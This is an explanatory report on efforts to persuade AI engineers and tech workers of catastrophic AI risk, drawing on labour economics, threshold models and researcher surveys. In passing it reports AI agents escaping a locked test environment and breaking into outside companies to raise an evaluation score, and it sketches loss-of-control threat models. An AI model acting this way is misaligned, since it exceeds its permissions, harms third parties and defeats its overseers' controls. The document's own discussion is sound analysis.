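# Persuading AI Engineers and Technology Workers to Take Safety Seriously: What Has and Has Not Worked

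## The workers, the risks and what counts as success

For more than a decade, people who fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe have tried to convince the engineers and researchers who build it of the danger. They have written papers and open letters, held conferences, protested, recruited, and sometimes publicly resigned from AI companies. They want support for AI safety, meaning work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, and often for slower development. Their efforts raise the questions of whether the people who build AI can come to believe that it may be catastrophically dangerous, and whether that belief changes what they build.

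By late 2026, many AI workers took the risks seriously. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement whose signatories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, should that become necessary. In November, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report that many employees of the two companies doubted that anyone could safely release their strongest internal models. Whether someone persuaded these workers or they already held these views when they took the job is a separate question, as is what effect their views have had on the models.

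### Four audiences

"The people who build AI" covers at least four groups. Academic machine-learning researchers work in universities and publish much of the field's open research. Engineers and researchers at frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general models. Managers at those companies decide what to train and when to release it. The fourth group is the much larger technology workforce of software engineers, cloud specialists and contractors, most of whom never work on a frontier model. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) groups researchers, students, campaigners and some other technology workers together as an "AI community", but it also relays labour organisers' warning that power varies enormously across the industry, from a researcher with a doctorate to a gig worker paid by the task.

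The groups differ in what they can safely say at work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Those at frontier companies said that colleagues regularly discussed extreme scenarios and that leaders encouraged this. Academics described a culture that rewards scepticism, and one doctoral student said that anyone who raised such themes risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers also had evidence that outsiders lacked, because they had watched successive models disprove earlier arguments about what AI could not do. University researchers may therefore dismiss an argument that persuades someone at OpenAI, regardless of its merits.

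Studies also differ in what they mean by "industry." Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts to rate on a five-point scale how much they agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. Industry respondents agreed slightly more than academics did (an average of 3.57 against 3.27), which looks like the reverse of the pattern in the interviews. There were only about 18 industry respondents, so the gap could easily be noise, and the interviews dealt with a narrower topic. But the two results need not conflict, because an engineer who applies machine learning at an ordinary software firm has little in common on this subject with one who trains frontier models.

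Managers are a different case, because much of their dispute with worried insiders is about how to respond to a risk that both sides accept is real. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), grants that people could use AI to build biological weapons and that developers could lose control of a model. He wants slower development, yet calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Some insiders told Mills that companies should stop training new models, and several employees of frontier companies said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

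### The claim they are asked to accept

In this debate, catastrophic risk means the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% both take the risk seriously in some sense, but they may want quite different policies.

One route to catastrophe is misuse, in which an AI system does what its user wants, and the user wants to do something terrible, such as make a pathogen or attack a power grid.

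The other main route is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely difficult or impossible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, sets out three conditions for this. The systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to use that ability in harmful ways, and people must deploy them where they have the access to do damage.

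Work on alignment mostly targets the tendency. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers train a modern model by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and what it learns may differ from what they wanted. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still made its way competently to the old location.

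A more alarming case came in July 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. The catastrophic version of the claim is that more capable systems could fail in a similar way and do damage too large for anyone to reverse.

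Recursive self-improvement would leave less time to prevent either outcome. In this process, AI systems do much of the work of building their more capable successors, which then do the same work faster. Part of this is already ordinary practice. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code. The July signatories, whose text is reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, warned of development that "accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

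Experts disagree about how likely these risks are. Some think human extinction is plausible. Others, as Bengio and colleagues note, argue that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. A sceptical engineer may therefore reject any one of several steps in the argument for risk, and defending a different step will not persuade them.

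Workers also campaign about bias, privacy, copyright and military contracts, but success there is only indirect evidence about campaigns on AI safety. Law and research increasingly make the same distinction. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy and copyright from their 2026 edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, as focused on catastrophic risk rather than on bias, misinformation or privacy. However, the law's threshold for catastrophic risk is far below extinction. An analysis by the California State Assembly puts it at a single incident that kills or badly hurts over 50 people, or that causes over $1 billion in lost or damaged property. An engineer could accept that such an incident may happen and still think talk of extinction is absurd.

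Military work is harder to separate cleanly. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* describes nearly a thousand workers urging their companies to resist US military pressure to loosen restrictions on the use of AI. The dispute included fully autonomous weapons, which worry many people who also fear loss of control. But the workers' request differs from asking a company to slow frontier development, because a company can refuse a customer's terms and keep building its models as before, while slowing development means holding back its main product.

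### Five outcomes

Persuasion can succeed at five levels, here in rough order from weakest to strongest:

1. A changed belief. A person gives the risk a higher probability, or more importance, than before. Showing this takes at least two measurements of the same person.
2. A public statement. A worker signs a letter or speaks to the press. The signature shows what the person will say openly, and may come from somebody who has believed it for years.
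3. A changed job or project. An engineer moves from capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful, to safety work, or refuses an assignment, or resigns.
4. A changed company decision. Management delays a model, drops a contract or adopts a rule that binds its own staff.
5. A changed law. A government imposes a duty on every developer within its reach, including those whose staff and managers remain unconvinced.

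The outcomes are ordered by how much each constrains what companies build, but not every campaign moves through them in sequence. Legislators can act without hearing from engineers, and managers can reassign staff who have not changed their minds. Company decisions changed people's jobs at Anthropic, which was also shifting a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, as one reader pointed out in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

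A 2024 letter from AI company employees supporting a California bill succeeded as a public statement, but it did not change OpenAI's position or, that year, the law. The bill, SB 1047, would have regulated the developers of the most powerful models and protected employees who spoke up about their dangers. According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta publicly supported it that September. Signing carried some risk. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counts 113 names and relays a finding that 37 of them worked for companies opposing the bill, including 15 at OpenAI. OpenAI continued to oppose the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it later that month. The visible influence on the bill's text came from a company. Fortune (2024) reports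 that Anthropic was heavily involved in amendments under which a developer would be punished only if its model harmed the public.

One reason for such gaps is competition. The signatories of July 2026 said that no company could realistically slow down alone. Axios likens this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by pressing on whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Under those conditions, development could continue at full speed even if every engineer in the industry were convinced of the danger. Belief in the danger can even be a reason to build AI. Amodei explains the founding of Anthropic partly by the hope that a careful company would pull its rivals towards safer practice and so leave the world at less risk than if it did not exist.

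### Who answers, and what would have happened anyway

Much of the evidence about persuasion comes from people who chose to give it, and this self-selection can make a group look more or less worried than it is. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey at Harvard University, is an extreme case. The audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment was about 50% before the event began, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The wording and date also differed, but people who attend an evening event on AI risk are clearly not typical. Specialist panels have the same weakness. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, includes a warning that those who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more concerned than their colleagues.

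Field emailed 1,090 people and 111 responded, a response rate of 10%. Of those, 77%, or about 85 people, agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The share among everyone invited would be 8% if all the non-respondents disagreed and 98% if they all agreed. Neither extreme is believable, but we can't tell from the replies alone where the true share lies between them.

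Field gave each respondent one of four texts at random, so a difference in how the four groups reacted would be fair evidence of the texts' effects on those respondents. It would not show how the other 979 people would have reacted.

Selection also affects where people work. Company researchers told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave academia for frontier companies. If so, the companies could end up with more worried people than the universities even if nobody changed their mind. The interviews are good evidence of how people reason about the risk, but they are poor evidence of how common that reasoning is because the participants selected themselves, with 25 of the 182 invited researchers accepting.

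The other recurring difficulty is establishing cause. The counterfactual effect of an action is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe what would have happened. An engineer's sincere resignation over safety may have almost no effect on the company's models if the company hires an equally able replacement within a month, but a large effect if it cannot find one.

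Company decisions raise the same problem. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The announcement came four months after the employees' statement, so staff pressure may have contributed, but Anthropic had already called for a coordinated pause mechanism in June, before the statement. OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape a week before the statement appeared, and Axios reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The staff may have persuaded their managers, or managers who already favored such steps may have found their staff's support useful. Amodei, as quoted by StanislavKrym, says that Anthropic acted proactively to improve security and alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay. His account is relevant evidence, but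 a chief executive has an obvious interest in presenting a costly decision as the company's own idea.

Better evidence would be a company that refused a demand on record before its staff protested and reversed its decision soon after, ideally while a similar company with quieter staff did not change. Such comparisons are hard to find among frontier developers. Field and colleagues counted only five of these developers, and each watches the others closely.

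## Why a company might listen to its engineers

A manager who disagrees with a worried engineer can usually proceed anyway. Social scientists have two broad explanations for why a manager might give way. The engineer may persuade the manager through expertise, or the workforce may be able to harm the company if the manager refuses.

### Quitting and speaking up

The terms "exit" and "voice" come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who object to what an organisation does can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). *The Two Faces of Unionism* (Freeman and Medoff, 1979) illustrates the choice with a diner whose soup is too salty. The diner can find another restaurant or tell the chef. At work, exit means quitting, and voice means talking to the employer about what ought to change.

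Freeman and Medoff, who studied trade unions, thought workers had to speak up together to be effective. Better lighting or a fairer grievance procedure benefits everybody, so each worker is tempted to let someone else ask for it. Workers also fear punishment, because an employer can fire someone who complains alone. Both problems apply to AI safety. A stricter testing rule would protect every employee whether or not they had argued for it, and most of the benefit would go to people outside the company.

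US labour law, as Freeman and Medoff described it, protected workers who acted together but not an individual acting alone. *The Relative Bargaining Power of Employers and Unions in the Global Information Age* (Dau-Schmidt and Ellis, 2010) reports that this collective protection excludes many professionals and even employees with minimal supervisory duties. Many senior AI researchers could be among those excluded.

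A less obvious weakness of exit is that the AI workers most ready to leave may not want more caution. Freeman and Medoff argue that a company without a union mainly adjusts to its "marginal" workers, the ones who will come or go if conditions change, and can largely ignore people who are stuck. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that top researchers care deeply about access to computing power, influence over what gets built and freedom to pursue their preferred technical approach. A company trying to keep them might offer more computing power, which would speed up the work that worries their colleagues. Each worried researcher who quits also leaves one fewer person to argue for caution inside the company.

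Lewin objects that Freeman and Medoff stress voice and neglect power, which any account of workplace conflict needs to include. An engineer may be heard at every meeting and still lose every argument. Belfield's 2020 paper is useful here because it considers both expertise and power.

### When experts persuade

Belfield, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wanted to explain why AI researchers and technology workers had won several disputes between 2013 and 2019. In one, Google decided not to renew its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, after staff protested. He first treated these people as what political scientists call an "epistemic community", a network of specialists with shared beliefs and recognised authority on a policy question. A classic example is the nuclear scientists and strategists who played a key role in the debate over the 1972 Anti-Ballistic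 Missile Treaty.

Belfield took from Cross's *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (2013) five conditions that make such a community more persuasive:

1. The issue is uncertain and prominent.
2. The experts have access to decision-makers and understand what they and the other parties want.
3. The field has "policy field coherence". It has respected quantitative data, it concerns technical systems, and the experts' goals fit the norms of existing institutions.
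4. The experts get involved early, while the terms of the debate are still open, or during a phase that officials treat as technical.
5. The experts are credible, and they are more united and more certain than their opponents.

Belfield thought that all five broadly held in 2020. He expected the experts to keep their access and status, and the subject to remain complex enough to make their advice valuable. He also expected the subject to become less novel and more political, and the terms of debate to become more fixed. The opportunity for influence might therefore shrink, though he doubted it would disappear, because new capabilities would keep creating new policy problems. He left open whether the community would stay united.

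Much of this looks right in 2026. OpenAI reportedly helped word the July 2026 staff statement, which suggests that access remains good. Some of the terms of debate have become more fixed. California, for example, has written a definition of catastrophic risk into law.

Evidence is a weaker point. Researchers can count how often a system makes mistakes or treats groups unequally, and Belfield gave such figures as an example of respected data. He warned that campaigners against autonomous weapons had no comparable figures on humanitarian harm, and wouldn't have them until somebody deployed the weapons. The problem is worse for people who fear extinction, because conclusive data would arrive too late to use. Lesser incidents, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents, can show that systems behave dangerously, but a sceptic can still deny that they could ever cause extinction.

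AI workers may also be divided. The interviews by Field and colleagues suggest that university and company researchers now have quite different cultures on this subject. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) accepts Belfield's account of where AI workers' influence came from, but adds that their resistance seems to have lessened in recent years. Reis was writing before the July statement, about activism in general and military work in particular.

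The five conditions rest on limited evidence. Cross criticizes most research on expert communities for looking narrowly at groups of scientists, one case at a time. The conditions are probably more useful as a checklist than for predicting who will win.

### When workers can make refusal expensive

If persuasion fails, staff can try to bargain. Dau-Schmidt and Ellis define bargaining power as the ability to get an opponent to agree to one's terms. It depends on how much each side can hurt the other by refusing to agree, and how well each can limit its own losses. In an ordinary strike, the employer loses sales while the workers lose wages and perhaps their jobs. Belfield applied Dau-Schmidt and Ellis's five economic factors to AI.

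| Factor | What strengthens workers | Belfield's assessment in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The company cannot stockpile it | Favourable: online services need constant maintenance, and companies that serve consumers are sensitive to public opinion |
| Production | The work needs great skill, and a skeleton crew cannot do it | Favourable: replacements are hard to find |
| Economic conditions | Demand for the product is high and replacement workers are few | Favourable, but the supply of specialists is growing |
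| Structure of bargaining | Large unions face small employers | Unfavourable: few workers belong to unions, and non-disclosure agreements limit what even former staff can say |
| Commitment | Workers stick together | Fairly strong: in a small UK survey, 16% of people in AI had left a company over products they thought might be harmful, against 5% of all technology workers |

Belfield concluded that the successes depended on a coherent shared culture and on scarce talent. AI researchers attended the same few conferences, published on the same free sites and had strong norms of responsibility and mutual support. Their scarcity was harder to measure, and estimates of the talent pool ranged from about 22,400 people to 300,000. Salaries were better evidence of it, since specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in pay and stock. Demis Hassabis, the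 head of DeepMind, said in 2019 that researchers' best option was to "vote with their feet", because there were too few of them to meet demand.

He expected companies to continue needing highly skilled staff and selling services that they could not stockpile, and employers to keep their structural advantage in bargaining. He was least sure about talent and culture, the two most important factors in his explanation. Governments were paying for more doctorates, and many new specialists would arrive within a few years, although demand might grow even faster. Newcomers who had not spent years at the same small conferences might feel less solidarity, but university courses on AI ethics might strengthen it.

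An appendix to the paper helps explain why a campaign against weapons work has an advantage that a campaign for slower development lacks. When Belfield wrote, few leading US AI organisations did research on autonomous weapons for the government. Government, managers and staff were all "veto players", meaning that changing this required the agreement of each group, so staff could win by withholding theirs. Frontier companies already keep building stronger models, so staff who want to slow down are asking for a change, and managers can block it by doing nothing. Staff could still stop work, but the outcome would then depend on how much the stoppage hurt the company.

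### Scarcity and automation in 2026

Demand for top engineers has outgrown supply. In May 2026, Obsolete's *AI worker power is near its peak* described pay packages worth a billion dollars and called the people who train frontier models irreplaceable for now. High pay strengthens their position because it shows how much the company thinks it would lose without them and gives them savings to live on if they quit. But it also gives them more to lose, especially when much of it comes as shares.

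Very few people get such offers, and the workforce around them has grown since Belfield wrote, when Anthropic did not yet exist. In a larger workforce, one ordinary engineer's departure matters less, and leverage becomes concentrated in the few people whom rivals would pay a fortune to hire. If those few are relaxed about the risks, a much larger number of worried colleagues may have little influence unless they act together.

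Outside the frontier companies, the threat to leave has probably weakened. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 44 US organisers from 28 workplaces, whose jobs ranged from engineering to gig work. Several, including engineers, were unemployed, some for well over a year. Layoffs had frightened their colleagues into silence. Workers on H-1B visas, which tie their right to stay in the country to their employer, also feared deportation. One organiser wanted to scream at colleagues who planned to quit: "But where are you going to go?" The researchers recruited partly through organising networks, so their sample probably overrepresents people who had run into trouble. The interviews are weak evidence about the prospects of a star researcher at OpenAI, but they cast doubt on Belfield's assumption that many technology workers could easily find a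 similarly well-paid job.

Automation may come to matter more than any of this. Belfield worried that new graduates would make researchers easier to replace, and now AI itself might do so. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe AI systems as increasingly integral to research at leading AI companies. In Dau-Schmidt and Ellis's terms, managers are acquiring a skeleton crew that cannot strike. *AI safety has 12 months left*, a 2026 LessWrong post, makes the same point about the threat to quit, which works only if a departure creates a problem the company cannot solve another way. Axios reports that some researchers worry their bargaining power could diminish as AI automates more of the work of improving models.

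How replaceable engineers are depends less on the share of code that AI writes than on how much of the remaining work requires knowledge and judgement that few people have. If one engineer directing AI agents now does the work of five, her departure loses the company the output of five people when nobody else understands the project, but almost nothing when a colleague can take over her agents in an afternoon. At present this seems to favour the staff, at least the senior ones, but the advantage will shift to managers if models keep getting better at judgement. Staff who expect this have a reason to press their demands soon, and to ask for contracts or laws that will still bind the company after they lose their leverage.

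It is less clear whether staff could hurt a company by stopping work on its next model. The company could keep selling the models it had already trained, though these would lose value quickly if rivals kept releasing better ones.

Workers have made their biggest gains in organising. UK staff at Google DeepMind voted to unionise in May 2026, which Obsolete calls a first for a frontier AI company. Workers can also organise across companies, as Google and OpenAI staff did earlier that year when they signed the letter on military AI. Organising across companies matters when no company wants to slow down alone.

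### Why people who agree stay silent

Even a workforce with plenty of bargaining power may not use it. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) showed how a group can fail to act even when nearly everyone in it would be willing to act under the right conditions. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act alone, and someone with a threshold of 50 waits for 50 others.

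Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a different threshold, from 0 to 99, for how many others must be rioting before they join. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, and the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

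In general, let *F*(*x*) be the proportion of the group whose threshold is *x* or lower, and let *r*(*t*) be the proportion who have joined by time *t*. At each step, everyone whose threshold has been reached joins, so *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)). The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the original crowd, *F*(0) is 1%, *F*(1%) is 2%, and so on until everyone has joined. In the altered crowd, *F*(1%) is still 1%, so no one joins after the first 1%.

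Granovetter suggested applying his threshold model to strikes. Striking is riskier when few others join, so he expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it, meaning that more colleagues would have to strike before they did. By the same reasoning, an engineer on an H-1B visa should have a higher threshold than a colleague with permanent residence.

Open letters can work in a similar way. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 engineers all think their company should slow down, and that they add their names to a public letter one at a time. If their thresholds match those of the altered crowd, only one person signs. Managers will probably conclude that only one engineer wants to slow down, when all 100 do. Granovetter warned against inferring what a group's members want from what the group does.

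Anonymous signing would lower the thresholds by reducing the personal risk. If each engineer's threshold above 0 fell by one, someone would be willing to sign second, and eventually all 100 would sign. But they would still need a running total they trusted, and managers can more easily dismiss anonymous signatures. Engineers would also lose the encouragement of seeing colleagues sign. One organiser whom Sum and colleagues interviewed grew more comfortable supporting a union after seeing co-workers do so openly on the messaging service Slack.

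Another solution is to collect signatures privately and publish them together only if they reach an agreed minimum, so that nobody has to be one of only two public signatories. With a minimum of 50, everyone whose threshold is 49 or lower can safely sign. In the altered group that is exactly 50 people, so the organiser publishes the letter, and the other 50 then join one by one. A minimum of three would be enough to get past the gap. If too few people sign, the organiser publishes nothing, and nobody is exposed unless the list leaks.

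Real groups are probably less fragile than the example. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to such gaps. Somebody who signs on impulse, for instance, can restart a process that would otherwise have stopped. Even so, the model suggests that the number of signatures is an unreliable measure of how many people a campaign has persuaded. A campaign could make dozens of cautious engineers somewhat less cautious without gaining a single name, and a better signing procedure could add 100 names without changing anyone's mind.

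### The sceptical view

Sceptics doubt that worried staff have much influence. They argue that companies can replace most of the people who object, and that the few they cannot replace have too much money at stake.

Replacement has weakened other workers. Dau-Schmidt and Ellis describe how employers in rich countries learned to subcontract work abroad, so that strikers could lose their jobs even if they were more productive than their replacements. An AI company might replace its engineers with graduates, a rival's staff or its own models. A researcher who leaves one frontier company for another may change only where the work gets done. This argument against engineers' leverage is weakest for the most sought-after researchers. A company that will pay a fortune to keep someone should also be willing to change a policy to keep them, though it may well prefer to pay.

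The financial argument is harder to answer, because owning shares can unite employees as effectively as common beliefs can. During OpenAI's board crisis in 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave unless the company reinstated its chief executive. They had leverage and could act together, but they used that power to restore a leader rather than to demand slower development. A source told Axios that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has worried about new recruits who come for the money rather than the mission. If rapid hiring brings in many such people, a larger workforce could agree less about the company's risks even as it becomes more united about its value.

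Money does not explain everything. Axios also found that status, ambition and ideological differences influence where researchers go, and the Google staff who opposed Project Maven were asking their employer to give up revenue. But Google could drop that contract without much harm to its business or its employees' shares. If the sceptics are right, staff should win concessions of that size fairly often, but lose or stay quiet when a demand threatens the value of their shares.

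## Surveys of what AI researchers believe about catastrophic risk

The pressure that worried staff can apply depends partly on how many of them there are. Most of the evidence on their numbers comes from surveys of people who publish AI research, and two of the largest seem to contradict each other. In one, the typical researcher gave AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction or something comparably bad, while in the other, only about 3% named that danger as their greatest worry. The answers date from 2023 and 2024 and may not reflect what the field believes now.

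### A chance of one in twenty

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, received survey answers from 352 AI researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The first two surveys went only to authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The third, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), was aimed at people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading conferences and journals. The researchers found email addresses for 92% of them. They kept the invitation vague so that it would not mainly attract people with strong views about risk, and they offered everyone $50 after a trial in which payment raised the response rate. About 18,500 invitations reached a working address, and 15% of those people answered.

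Each respondent saw one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. Nearly all respondents also estimated how good or bad the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence" would be. The term means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Outcome whose probability respondents estimated in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
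| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| High-level machine intelligence has "extremely bad" effects, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

The median is the middle answer. The means are higher because a minority of respondents gave very large numbers. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

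Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that headlines in January 2024 said researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The headlines overstated the answers, because the questions asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent could have had in mind a future in which everyone survives but machines or their owners make all the decisions. AI Impacts concedes in its *FAQ* on the survey's method that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the share is low.

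Grace and colleagues found that 68% of the researchers they surveyed thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Those researchers already accept that the danger exists, so someone trying to persuade them doesn't need to establish it. They build AI anyway because the likely benefits seem larger.

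### Changes since 2016

The median chance that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, the last of these after ChatGPT had appeared and two prominent open letters had warned about AI. This is some evidence that a decade of argument had not made researchers more afraid of extinction. Concern fell on some measures. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance dropped from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, although answers to the direct questions about extinction hardly changed.

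This is weaker evidence against persuasion than it looks. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so opinion can shift a good deal before the median moves from 5% to 10%. AI Impacts also drew a new sample each time from a fast-growing field, so less worried newcomers could have offset growing worry among established researchers.

Support for safety research grew after 2016. In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, 69% of respondents wanted society to give it more priority, up from 49% in 2016, and the figure was 70% in 2023. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues ran a survey in 2019 that put a similar question to 524 researchers who had published at leading conferences. About two-thirds wanted more priority for safety, so most of the increase probably came between 2016 and 2019, well before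 ChatGPT made AI risk a popular subject.

That increase does not show that researchers grew more afraid of catastrophe, since someone could want much more safety research while dismissing the risk of extinction. Grace and colleagues defined safety research as work mainly aimed at reducing the risks of AI rather than improving its capabilities. Their examples included long-term existential risk, but also making algorithms easier to interpret and studying how policy could spread AI's benefits.

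A question about alignment was closer to the argument that campaigners make. It summarised the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the problem, in which an advanced AI system gives you exactly what you ask for and not what you want. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

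Respondents to Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey were also split on what pace of global AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, with 35% choosing slower, 27% the current speed and 38% faster. Opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The two results are not directly comparable, because Grace and colleagues asked about AI progress in general and told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect every project equally. Someone could want to slow the few most powerful models while hoping for faster progress everywhere else.

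AI Impacts has also published a 2024 survey round, with answers from 1,580 researchers. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

### What worries researchers most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) argue that asking for probabilities is the wrong approach. They object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for the probability of extinction leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Their own survey, run in June and July 2024, included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

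They received 3,718 answers, and sorted them by hand into about 50 categories, allowing up to three per answer. No category dominated.

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Slowing progress | 1.0% |

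In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes spending a summer reading and coding researchers' answers, and came away thinking that the field's concerns were far more varied and immediate than talk of extinction suggests. One researcher, whose answer was coded as malicious use, denied being worried about a rogue superintelligence and feared what people would do with much stupider systems. The share who named existential risk was about the same in universities and in industry.

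Existential risk ranked low partly because of how the team drew its categories. It counted "alignment and control", "existential risk", "advanced AI", "disempowerment" and general "safety" separately. Together they could account for as much as 12% of answers, which would put them above malicious use, although the true total is lower if some answers fell into two of these categories. The team also split worries about how people use AI into several categories, which together made up nearly 25% of answers. Loss of control was a minority concern under any of these groupings.

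Catastrophic misuse is harder to find in the data. A researcher who feared that terrorists would use AI to engineer a pandemic would presumably have been counted under malicious use, along with one who worried about petty fraud. Karanam notes that few of the people who wrote about misuse gave a specific case. So the 3.4% leaves out an unknown number of people who worried most about a catastrophe that humans would cause deliberately.

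Respondents' main worries varied with their beliefs about where the technology is heading. About half of the sample agreed that artificial general intelligence (loosely, AI that matches people across most kinds of work) is inevitable. O'Donovan and colleagues report that even in this group, only 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were more likely to name hype (10% against 2%), and warnings about superintelligence may sound to them like more of the exaggeration they already dislike.

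### How both results can be true

A researcher could give AI a 5% chance of causing extinction and still worry more about misuse, because she thinks it 90% likely that criminals will use AI in attacks that kill 100,000 people over the coming decades. Her extinction estimate would match the median in the AI Impacts survey. If the UCL team asked for the one thing that most worries her, she would say "misuse" and join the large majority who did not mention extinction. A hundred researchers with her views would produce a median of 5% in the first survey and no mentions of existential risk in the second.

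The AI Impacts survey asked respondents how likely they thought specific outcomes were, while the UCL survey measured what came to mind first without prompting. The UCL result therefore doesn't show that 97% of researchers dismiss extinction, nor does the AI Impacts result show that they worry about it much. When AI Impacts asked about a wider range of dangers, its respondents answered much like the UCL sample, with 86% saying that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

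Her answer to the UCL question is still puzzling if she takes her own numbers seriously. If all of her 5% refers to extinction, it implies 400 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion, compared with 90,000 from the attacks. By this measure, extinction should worry her over 4,000 times as much. She may not weigh dangers by expected deaths, since most people worry more about things that are likely and close. She may not trust the 5%, because she produced it in a few seconds for a survey, or she may think she can't do anything useful about extinction.

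These explanations call for different kinds of persuasion. She already agrees that extinction is possible, so more arguments for that would not help. If she distrusts her estimate, evidence from real AI systems might make her more confident in it. If she thinks the problem is hopeless, a research project she could join next month would probably help more than arguments or evidence.

### Who did not answer

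Fifteen percent is a respectable response rate for a survey of this size, but the 85% who didn't respond could hold different views. After all, the self-selected Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* was far more worried than these researchers.

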